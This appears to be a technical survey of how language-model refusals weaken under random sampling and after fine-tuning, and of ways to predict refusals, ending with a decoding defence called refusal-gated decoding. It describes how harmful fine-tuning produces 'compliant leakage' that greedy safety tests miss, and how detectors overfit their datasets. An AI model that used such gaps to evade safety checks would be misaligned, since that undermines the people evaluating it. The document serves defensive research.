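One test sampled responses at various temperatures and truncation settings. The share of harmful instructions that produced a harmful response fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one benchmark and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The model lost little general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its score on grade-school mathematics barely changed.

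This is the most direct evidence that shallow training contributes to the loss of refusals under random sampling, because deeper training greatly reduced the problem. But it comes from one older model, and the test changed several decoding settings at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. It finds that standard DPO can suppress tokens beyond the first few, though not very strongly. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version the paper proposes.

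Models also seem to retain information about harm well past the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate as the response got longer. The state at the last ordinary token was much less informative than the state at the marker. So the problem with shallow training may be less what the model can recognise than whether that recognition affects the next word. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

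### Compliant leakage

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a refusal can become much weaker without changing the greedy response. For example, suppose further training lowers the probability of a refusal token from 0.99 to 0.60 and raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.40. Greedy decoding still picks the refusal token every time, but sampling picks "Sure" 40% of the time at T=1 and 45% at T=2.

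*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports on models protected by Booster, a defence meant to help a model withstand further training on harmful examples (harmful fine-tuning). Booster adds a term to the original safety training that limits how much the model would learn from such examples. After harmful fine-tuning, the defended model looked safe under greedy decoding but not under random sampling. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones while the top token stayed the same, a pattern the paper calls compliant leakage.

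Booster misses leakage that builds up over many training steps because its added term looks only one step ahead and considers tokens one at a time. The proposed fix directly penalises the leakage over the whole sequence of steps during fine-tuning, and it consistently reduced harmful output under random sampling. The finding concerns one defence and deliberately harmful training data, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have leaked in this way.

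All greedy tests share this blind spot, as Joshi and colleagues note. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring what such tests miss, as the total probability of all harmful continuations within $L$ tokens:

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Two models that both refuse a prompt can have very different values of $H_L$. There are too many possible continuations to add up, so in practice estimating $H_L$ means drawing samples and counting the harmful ones.

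Several other methods also try to protect refusal tokens during fine-tuning. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, constrain the scores of important tokens taken from a model's standard refusals. Wang and Ouyang (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, likewise constrain a small set of safety tokens. Qi and colleagues instead limit changes at the first five positions. They multiply the usual training signal for each token by

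$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at one and shrinks as the new model makes a training token more probable than the original model did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster, and they set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

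Fine-tuning Llama-2 to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, even though the data was entirely harmless. With the constraint, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The constraint was hardly necessary for Gemma, whose rate was 2.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

These results provide little evidence about leakage, however, because Qi and colleagues sampled at T=0.9 with top-p 0.6 by default. If a refusal token still has at least 60% of the probability after temperature scaling, top-p 0.6 removes every other token. A model could therefore leak nearly 40% of the first-token probability to other tokens and still start with the refusal token every time in this test.

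### Refusals in different words

Temperature changes how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the 1,019 harmful prompts that it refuses under greedy decoding. They first checked for a "hard" opening, meaning one on their list of known refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I". They then searched the remaining refusals for softer phrases such as "I must emphasize", and after that for an acknowledgment ("I understand") accompanied by a decline. The last group contains refusals that only the panel of judge models recognised. As shares of all samples, including those that did not refuse, the results were:

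| Form of refusal | T=1.0 | T=1.5 | T=2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Softer phrase | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgment and decline | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Recognised only by the judges | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

In Qwen2.5, hard openings fell by 25 percentage points between T=1.0 and T=2.0, but refusals of all kinds fell by only about 3 points. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the shallow-alignment explanation, in which a model complies as soon as it misses its stock opening. Qwen2.5 has many other ways to refuse, and most of the probability lost by the stock phrases seems to go to them.

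Two features of the method may distort these figures. The list of openings came partly from responses generated with greedy decoding and at T=1.0, so it probably misses some explicit refusals that appear mainly at T=2.0. The number of responses that only the judges counted as refusals nearly tripled, and these include indirect ones such as "I would advise against" a stereotype. If the judges overcount refusals, they probably do so most in this group, which would make the drop in refusals at T=2.0 look smaller than it is.

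### Inside Qwen2.5

Howard and colleagues also looked for traces of refusal inside Qwen2.5-7B, which processes text through 28 successive blocks of computation. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after a given block into next-token scores as if it were the final state. These scores give a rough idea of which word the model is heading towards after each block.

In 17 greedy refusals, "sorry" was never the top prediction at block 18, but it was in 14 at block 22 and in all 17 by block 23. The word that begins the refusal itself ("cannot", or the first part of "can't" or "don't") was the top prediction in 10 at block 22 and in 15 at the final block. The apology therefore becomes visible late in the computation, though whether the model will refuse can already be predicted from its state at the end of the prompt.

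A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, which break the internal state down into a large number of "features", only a few of them active at any one time. Howard and colleagues screened for features that were more active when the model was about to refuse. They matched each with a control feature that was active about as often but had little connection to refusal. They followed two refusal features closely, one from block 19 and one from block 27. The table shows how often each was active over the first four tokens of responses to harmful prompts:

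| Feature | T=1 | T=2 | T=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 19 | 32.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Block 27 | 48.7% | 41.4% | 35.5% |

Across the wider set of features, the median refusal feature lost 3.9 points between T=1 and T=2, while the median control gained 0.3, so the decline is not a general effect of temperature on features. The block 27 feature still appeared at least once in about 79% of responses at every sampling temperature, so it was active at fewer positions rather than in fewer responses.

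The decline comes from responses that begin differently from the greedy response. Among the T=2 samples for prompts whose greedy response opens with a refusal, 57% repeated the first four greedy tokens exactly, and their features matched the greedy ones. Another 24% matched no known refusal opening, and the remaining 19% matched a different refusal opening. In that 19%, the block 27 feature was active at 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% in the samples that repeated the greedy opening.

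Temperature acts only on the final scores, so it cannot change the model's internal state for a given text. The features differ because the sampled words differ. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that temperature weakens the model's inclination to refuse, which then leads it to comply. The block 27 feature may just track the wording of an apology. An automated description, based on examples of when it was active, linked it to "safety framing or refusal-style wording". If so, a polite refusal in unusual words could activate it less without being any closer to compliance.

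The evidence for the block 19 feature is also weaker. On harmful prompts not used to choose the features, it was 11.5 points more active in responses with a refusal opening than in those without one, but the 95% interval ran from −37.8 to 39.9. Only three responses to these prompts lacked a refusal opening.

The logit lens also doesn't locate the point where the refusal is determined, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. It shows when a particular word becomes readable in the model's output vocabulary, and earlier blocks may hold the same information in another form. The model also may not use the information that can be read from its internal state. Howard and colleagues trained a readout to distinguish ten categories of harm from the state at the end of the prompt. It already scored 0.903 at the first block, compared with 0.937 at block 22, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

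A model can also comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that had started to comply with some harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. In the models' internal state at the request itself, the requests they complied with still looked about as harmful as those they refused. The two groups differed only at the last token before the response, where the internal state for the requests they complied with had shifted towards the harmless side.

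In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues compared ordinary autoregressive models with diffusion models, which can generate many tokens in parallel. They concluded that the sampling strategy affects safety separately from what the model has learned to represent, but they did not compare temperatures.

To find out whether the refusal features cause refusals, researchers would have to change the features directly. For example, they could suppress the block 27 feature while keeping the prompt and the opening words fixed, and check whether the model complies more often.

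## How can a system tell that a model is about to refuse?

A system can often tell that a model will refuse before the model produces any text. After the model processes a prompt, its internal state and first-token probabilities usually differ depending on whether it will refuse or answer. A system without access to either can generate some text and check that instead, which takes longer.

### Generating text and checking it

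The most direct signal is the refusal rate over many samples, which also takes the most computation to measure. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and counted those that began with typical refusal keywords. The aim was to detect toxic prompts, assuming that a model refuses these more often. In a test on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, the best cut-off for the refusal rate classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. With only one response per prompt, the figure was 78.0%.

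With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected none of the toxic prompts. Llama 2 apparently refused some benign prompts all 100 times, so no toxic prompt could score higher. For predicting refusals, a score of 100% on those benign prompts is correct, and sampling noise is the bigger problem. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 samples and 9.5 with ten. A developer can generate 100 responses per prompt when testing a model, but a live service can't do that before each reply.

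Matching a response's opening words requires generating only the start of one response. It works well when a model words its refusals uniformly. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". The method is less reliable over a wider range of prompts and models. Howard and colleagues matched greedy text against a list of refusal openings for each model, and over repeated runs they missed 715 of the 8,512 greedy refusals (8.4%) at least once. The miss rate was 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5.

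About 37% of the 715 missed refusals opened with a deflection, such as a statement of the assistant's purpose. Another 26% opened with an objection to the request, such as calling it illegal, and 25% were explicit refusals in wording not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". In only 31, the model opened as if it were complying and declined later. A longer list would catch some of the missed refusals, but many ordinary answers also open with phrases like "I can help".

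### First-token probabilities

The chance that a model refuses a prompt $x$ depends on which first token it draws and on how often each first token leads to a refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{refusal} \mid x, t)$$

The model computes $P(t \mid x)$ for every token anyway, but finding the second factor would require sampling. A common shortcut is to list the tokens that usually begin a refusal and add up their probabilities. If $R$ is the list, the refusal-token probability is

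$$P_R(x) = \sum_{t \in R} P(t \mid x)$$

This approximation treats every token on the list as certain to lead to a refusal and every other token as certain not to. Its accuracy depends on how the model usually begins refusals and other answers. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and evaluating dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B begins most refusals with "I". On harmless requests its first tokens vary more, and the most probable one, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. The token "I" would be a poor choice for a model that often begins its answers with "I'd be happy to help".

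In the small ToxicChat test, Hu and colleagues also tried detecting toxic prompts from the score of a single possible first token. "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" each gave an accuracy between 75.5% and 81.0%, about the same as using 100 samples. When no false alarms were allowed, the score for "I" detected 24% of the toxic prompts and the score for "Sorry" detected 5%.

Longer phrases can have tiny probabilities even when the model does refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B and fits a linear model to predict it. The cut-off that best separated refused from answered prompts was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. The raw value therefore can't be read as the chance of a refusal, and the cut-off has to come from labelled examples.

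A classifier can learn which tokens matter, so that nobody has to pick them by hand. The detector that Hu and colleagues built, called MULI, converts each first-token probability $p_t$ into log-odds, standardises it and gives it a weight:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_t w_t \cdot \text{norm}\!\left(\ln \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

Training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. MULI was trained on 5,082 ToxicChat prompts and tested on another 5,083, of which 362 were toxic. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 42.54% of the toxic prompts, while LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, detected 5.25%. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 97.7% and 95.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 92.9%. The comparison favours MULI because it was trained on prompts from the same dataset, while LlamaGuard ran with its default instructions.

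Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, used first-token scores to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. Their classifier finds the three training chats with the most similar first-token log-probabilities and takes a majority vote. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chats that really belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class that the classifier flags):

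$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 for refusals was 0.997 or 0.998 on three small models, 0.999 on two reasoning models, 0.995 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.987 on GPT-4o. The method doesn't need scores for every token, since it worked on the last two models, which expose only their 20 most probable tokens. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty chain of thought for the reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to a model that reasons before it responds.

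The F1 figures are less impressive than they look because the labels reflect each prompt's source, not whether the model refused it. Harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset counted as refusals, and everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset counted as ordinary conversation. Each harmful prompt also appeared twice, once alone and once at the end of a longer chat. Kainan and Zychlinski don't mention keeping both versions in the same set when they split the data for training and testing, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

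### A token that marks refusals

Developers can also train a model to label its own responses. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on responses that each began with one of two special tokens, "refuse" or "respond". The probability of the refuse token then indicates how likely the model is to refuse, and developers can also use it to adjust how often the model refuses. The system inserts the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold produces more refusals.

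On 1,379 test prompts, training with the two tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. F1 here measures whether the model refuses the prompts it should, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Kainan and Zychlinski. Refusals on harmless prompts that resemble refusable ones fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

The token usually matches the response that follows. A judge model labelled 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refuse token (3%) as answers, and many of these were disclaimers followed by an answer. It labelled 46 of the 323 responses that began with the respond token (14%) as refusals.

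Jain and colleagues also generated five responses per prompt. With the tokens, the five were either all refusals or all answers for 87% of prompts, compared with 81% without them. If the token were sampled at a high temperature, it would be a random draw like any other. Applying a threshold to its probability before temperature scaling would avoid this, but the text after the token could still drift. The main drawback is that the method requires fine-tuning the model.

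### Reading the internal state

A linear readout needs no generated text and no special training of the model. It takes the internal state $h$ at the last token of the prompt, a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. Howard and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ for each of their seven models on 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts. The target was whether the model's own greedy response was a refusal, as judged by the safety classifier WildGuard.

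The readouts had an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Once the internal states were available, scoring 100 prompts took 3.7 milliseconds on each of the two models timed.

Howard and colleagues measured these AUROC values on the same 500 prompts they used to choose the layer and regularisation strength. This makes the values too high, though probably only slightly, because the classifiers they chose among were similar. It matters more that the training and validation prompts all came from one dataset.

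A readout may simply detect the word the model is about to produce. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied factual questions that small models either answered wrongly or declined to answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a readout separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944. Pushing the internal state in the direction of refusal reliably produced a refusal opening, but only about a third of the responses went on to be refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state gave the same rate, so the direction seems to control how a response starts more than whether it becomes a refusal.

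The readouts that Howard and colleagues trained catch some refusals that a list of openings misses. On the 500 validation prompts, word matching missed 44 of Qwen2.5's refusals, and a high readout score caught 17 of those.

The last prompt token may not be the best place to detect a coming refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes interventions on the model's internal state at each position of a prompt. The interventions triggered refusals most often just after the harmful word, in the intermediate layers, and less often at the last position. This measures how strongly each position influences refusal, which is different from how well a readout there would predict it.

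### What each signal needs

| Signal | Extra work per prompt | Access to the model | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate over samples | Many responses | Text only | A way to recognise refusals |
| Opening words | A few greedy tokens | Text only | A list of refusal openings |
| Refusal-token probability | A sum | First-token probabilities | A list of tokens and a threshold |
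| First-token classifier | A small classifier | All first-token scores, or the top 20 | Labelled prompts |
| Trained refusal token | One token | Weights, for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and a threshold |
| Linear readout | A small classifier | Internal activations | Labelled responses and a choice of layer |

The last four signals are all available almost as soon as the model has processed the prompt, so in practice they differ mostly in the access and preparation they require. Outside developers can rarely see a commercial model's activations, but they may be able to get its top 20 token scores. All of the signals need some work for each new model, because models differ in vocabulary, internal representation and how they word a refusal.

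### Harmful, refused or unanswerable

A signal may track whether a prompt is harmful, whether this particular model will refuse it, or whether the model lacks the information to answer. These three properties nearly coincide on many test sets, but models seem to represent them differently.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern in ordinary chat models that *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports after fine-tuning. When a model accepted a harmful request, its internal state still represented the request as harmful at the end of the user's instruction, but not at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the instruction. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means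 perpendicular ones).

Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the refusal direction generally did not have this effect. A system that needs to predict refusals should therefore read the internal state at the end of the prompt, as Howard and colleagues do.

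Their data also allow a rough check of whether the readout only detects harm. On the 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 737 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and 58 of the 1,000 harmless ones. If a detector knew every harm label and nothing else, its AUROC for predicting these refusals would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{737}{795} + \frac{942}{1205}\right) \approx 0.85$$

The readout for this model reached 0.996 on the validation prompts, so it must use more than the harm label. (It could still be tracking how harmful a prompt is, if the model refuses the worst requests most reliably.)

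A model can appear to be about to refuse when the prompt is only missing information. Kainan and Zychlinski took instructions from Alpaca but left out the separate text that some instructions refer to, so one prompt was "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence below. They had labelled these prompts as ordinary conversation, but many had first-token scores close to those of the refusals. The model can't do the task, and the way it starts to explain this resembles the start of a safety refusal.

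They also asked the model for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt forbidding it to provide one. The ban moved the first-token scores towards the refusals, although the request is harmless. The scores therefore seem to reflect that the model is about to decline, whatever the reason.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap more carefully in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four similarly worded prompts. Each set has a question the model can't answer (about a fictional person, for example), a request it should decline on safety or privacy grounds, and an acceptable version of each. Readouts trained on the safety pairs also classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. Readouts trained on the knowledge pairs classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.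 A readout trained on safety refusals will therefore probably also flag many questions that the model can't answer.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals of incomplete, unsupported and harmful requests correspond to different directions inside the model, but that pushing along any of them makes the model refuse more in general.

If a system must distinguish between reasons for refusing, developers can train the model to produce a separate token for each one. Jain and colleagues did this for five categories, including safety and incomplete requests. Suppressing one category's token mostly left refusals in the other categories unchanged. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, which the model often marked with another category's token.

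The harm from the confusion depends on how the system handles flagged prompts. Blocking them all would turn away a user who forgot to paste a sentence. Returning the greedy response instead would do little harm, since that response would probably ask for the sentence.

### How far easy tests flatter the results

Harmful and harmless test prompts often come from different datasets, with different topics and phrasing, so a classifier can separate them without detecting harm or refusal. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained readouts to detect malicious prompts and got over 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. For one Llama-3.1-8B readout, it dropped from 99.5% to 29.0% on the harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%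 on the familiar datasets, without using the model's internal state.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Readouts trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly classified only 21–26% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. On the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words ("kill a Python process"), the readouts raised false alarms 40–80% of the time. Kainan and Zychlinski also used AdvBench and Alpaca, so counting words in the prompts might have given them an F1 almost as high.

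These readouts were meant to detect malicious prompts, whereas a refusal predictor should flag even a harmless prompt if the model will refuse it. The results therefore don't show that the readouts in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* would fail in the same way, but they do show that a score of 0.99 on one dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

Predicting a refusal is harder when the prompts are matched in wording. On the paired prompts that Son and colleagues wrote, readouts for safety refusals were only 82–86% accurate. They had just 213 pairs and chose the layer for a different purpose, so a better-tuned readout would probably be more accurate.

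Another check is to compare the readout with classifiers that use only the text of the question. Kazei found that the readout's accuracy beat the best of these by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin of 2.2 points was within the noise. All of Qwen3's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year, so the text alone was a strong clue to whether the model would refuse.

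A predictor can also be tested only on harmful prompts, where detecting harm doesn't help it predict refusals. Llama-3.2-3B refuses 62.7% of the harmful prompts that Habibi and colleagues collected. On a set with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, their linear model of 75 internal features predicted the outcome with 63.9% accuracy. Much higher accuracy is probably possible, because they chose features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted the linear model to the probability of "I can't" rather than to actual refusals.

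## How does refusal-gated decoding work, step by step?

Refusal-gated decoding (RGD) generates the first few tokens of a model's greedy response and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the tokens match one, RGD finishes the greedy response and returns it. If not, it discards them and samples a response at high temperature from the original prompt. RGD is a faster version of a simpler procedure that Howard and colleagues used as a baseline.

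### The simple version

The baseline generates a complete greedy response and checks whether it is a refusal. If so, the baseline returns that response. Otherwise, it discards the response and samples a new one at the chosen temperature.

This adds no cost when the model refuses, because the greedy response is the one the user gets. When the model answers, however, the system generates two full responses and uses only the second. Each token needs its own pass through the network, so a discarded response takes about as long to write as a returned one. If the model needs $a$ seconds to process the prompt and $b$ seconds per token, and both responses are $n$ tokens long, the total time grows by a factor of

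$$\frac{a + 2nb}{a + nb}$$

This factor approaches two as responses get longer. With responses of up to 128 tokens, Howard and colleagues measured factors between 1.93 and 1.99 at T=2.0. Running the two generations in parallel would reduce the delay but not the computation.

The baseline generates a full greedy response but checks only the opening for a refusal, using the same list as RGD. A developer could instead pass the whole response to a judge model such as WildGuard. That would probably catch more refusals with unusual openings, but the system would have to run a second model as well as generate the full response.

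### The compatibility test

RGD checks the greedy text while the model is still generating it. Let $q$ be the text of the greedy probe so far and $\mathcal{P}$ the list of refusal openings. The probe is compatible with a refusal if the list contains an opening $\pi$ for which

$$q \text{ is a prefix of } \pi \quad \text{or} \quad \pi \text{ is a prefix of } q$$

The first condition covers a probe that is too short to judge. "I" is a prefix of "I cannot", so the response could still become a refusal. The second condition covers a probe that already contains a complete refusal opening, such as "I cannot help with that".

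Once the second condition holds, it holds for the rest of the response, because adding words at the end doesn't change the beginning. RGD therefore judges a response only by its opening. If a model apologised with one of the listed phrases and then did the task anyway, RGD would still treat the response as a refusal and return it.

The full procedure is:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the serving software stores the intermediate results.
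2. The model generates one greedy token, and RGD runs the compatibility test. If the probe fails, RGD goes to step 5.
3. RGD repeats step 2 until the probe has three tokens. If the response ends before then and is still compatible, RGD returns it.
4. Greedy decoding continues until the probe becomes incompatible, the response ends or the probe reaches 128 tokens. If the probe has become incompatible, RGD goes to step 5. Otherwise it returns the probe as the response.
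5. RGD discards every probe token and samples a response from the original prompt, using the chosen temperature and the usual truncation rule.

An incompatible probe leads to step 5 whether it fails at the second token or the tenth, so the gate's three-token length shouldn't change which prompts get a greedy refusal. Checking after every token lets the software abandon most ordinary answers almost immediately. On prompts that the models answer, RGD added an average of 1.4 to 3.1 tokens, depending on the model.

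The 128-token cap matches the maximum response length in the experiments. A probe that reaches the cap goes to the user unchanged, so a service that allows longer responses would need a higher cap to avoid cutting some refusals off mid-sentence.

### Two prompts, token by token

Suppose the list contains only "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The first prompt is a harmful request, and Qwen2.5-7B's greedy response begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot".

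| Token | Probe so far | Result of the test | What RGD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Could become either opening | Continues |
| 2 | I'm | Could become "I'm sorry" | Continues |
| 3 | I'm sorry | Complete opening | Passes the three-token gate |
| 4 | I'm sorry, | Starts with a complete opening | Continues |
| 5 | I'm sorry, but | Starts with a complete opening | Continues |
| 6 | I'm sorry, but I | Starts with a complete opening | Continues |
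| 7 | I'm sorry, but I cannot | Starts with a complete opening | Continues to the end and returns the text |

The outcome is settled at the third token. The remaining steps only write out the refusal.

The second prompt asks which of two titles suits a short story better, and the greedy response begins "I think".

| Token | Probe so far | Result of the test | What RGD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Could become either opening | Continues |
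| 2 | I think | Matches neither opening | Discards both tokens and samples from the prompt |

The sampled response may also begin with "I think", or with anything else the sampler allows. If the greedy response had begun with "Here", RGD would have moved to sampling after one token.

### Restarting from the cached prompt

When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it needs again for every token it generates. Serving software stores them in a KV cache. RGD restarts from the same prompt, so it can reuse the cache and skip most of the work of processing the prompt again.

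According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, prefix caching shortens the processing of the prompt but not the generation of new tokens. Caching therefore makes RGD's restart quick but barely speeds up the simple version, which spends nearly all its extra time generating tokens.

The cache also keeps the discarded probe out of the new response. According to the design notes for vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the software divides text into fixed-size blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. A new request reuses a block only if all of these match. With blocks of 16 tokens, a 50-token prompt fills three blocks, with two tokens left over. If the probe is long enough to fill the fourth block, that block contains probe tokens, so it can't match anything in the restarted request. The model processes the last two prompt tokens again and reuses the rest.

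### Why released prompts keep their distribution

Let $g(x)$ be the model's greedy response to a prompt $x$, and let $G(x)$ be 1 if the gate recognises that response as a refusal and 0 if it releases the prompt to sampling. The probability that RGD returns a response $y$ is then

$$P_{\text{RGD}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if } y = g(x), \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{when } G(x) = 1 \\ P_T(y \mid x) & \text{when } G(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

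where $P_T$ is the model's ordinary sampling distribution at temperature $T$, after truncation. For a released prompt, this probability is a product over the tokens of the response:

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \prod_t P_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor depends only on the prompt and the previously sampled tokens, not on the probe. The gate's decision comes before any random draw, so it can't select for particular samples. A released prompt therefore gets exactly the same distribution as under direct sampling.

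Small changes to the procedure would break this guarantee. Suppose that at T=2.0 a response begins with "The" 60% of the time, "Honestly" 30% and "I" 10%, and that the probe began with "The". If RGD kept the probe and sampled from there, every response would begin with "The". If RGD instead sampled first and rejected any sample that began as a refusal, and 10% of samples did, every other response would be about 11% more likely than under direct sampling.

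The guarantee doesn't make the sampled responses safe. If the greedy response is a refusal that the list fails to recognise, RGD releases the prompt, and the refusal has no more protection than under direct sampling. A released prompt can also still produce a refusal by chance. Over a set of prompts, if RGD gates a share $s$ and the released prompts produce refusals at a rate $r$, the overall refusal rate is about

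$$s + (1 - s)\,r$$

RGD can refuse harmless prompts somewhat more often than greedy decoding does, because it keeps nearly all of the greedy refusals and adds the ones that random sampling produces.

### One refusal per prompt

Drawing ten responses to a gated prompt produces ten copies of the same refusal. Direct sampling would vary the wording, as it did for Qwen2.5. RGD gives up this variety by design, because sampling would bring back the risk of losing the refusal.

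Most users won't miss seeing different versions of a refusal. The lost variety matters more when the model refuses a harmless request. With direct sampling, a user who tries again may get an answer, but RGD returns the same refusal every time. RGD would also be a poor way to generate varied refusals for training data.

In practice, the greedy text can vary between runs because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to changes in how many requests a server processes together, which a user can't control.

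The state of the cache can also affect the probe. Howard and colleagues found that greedy decoding in vLLM occasionally changed with prefix caching, although the vLLM design notes describe caching as having no effect on a model's outputs. In 23 of the 715 greedy refusals that RGD released at least once, the live probe opened differently from the greedy response that the judges had labelled. All 23 came from Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Such a prompt may get a fixed refusal one time and a sampled response another. The sampled response still comes from the ordinary distribution, because the variation in the probe is independent of the sampler's random draws.

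### Learning the refusal openings

RGD's list starts with the refusal openings from JailbreakBench's detector and a small hand-written set. Like JailbreakBench, some other studies use a fixed list. For example, the list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, includes "sorry", "i apologize", "i can't" and "no,", and the software converts responses to lower case before checking them.

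Choosing the openings is difficult. For example, adding "no," to RGD's list would catch refusals such as "No, I cannot", which Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 sometimes produce and the list misses. But it would also match correct answers to yes-or-no questions when those answers begin with "No,". The harm would be limited, since the user would get the model's greedy answer instead of a sampled one, but responses to prompts that need no protection would lose variety.

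Howard and colleagues therefore add openings for each model automatically and require high precision. They use 1,000 WildJailbreak prompts for training and 500 for validation, each set half harmful and half harmless, and keep both separate from the test prompts. For every prompt, the model generates one greedy response and ten samples at T=1.0. This gives 11,000 training responses and 5,500 validation responses per model, and WildGuard labels each one as a refusal or non-refusal.

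The software then looks at the training refusals that the base detector misses and collects their first words as candidate openings. A candidate must be 4 to 12 tokens long, by a simple splitting rule that is separate from the model's own tokenizer. It must also occur in at least

$$\max(2, \lceil 0.01\,n \rceil)$$

of the $n$ refusals used in the search, so with 300 refusals it must occur in three. Next, the software calculates each candidate's precision over all the labelled training responses:

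$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{refusals that begin with it}}{\text{all responses that begin with it}}$$

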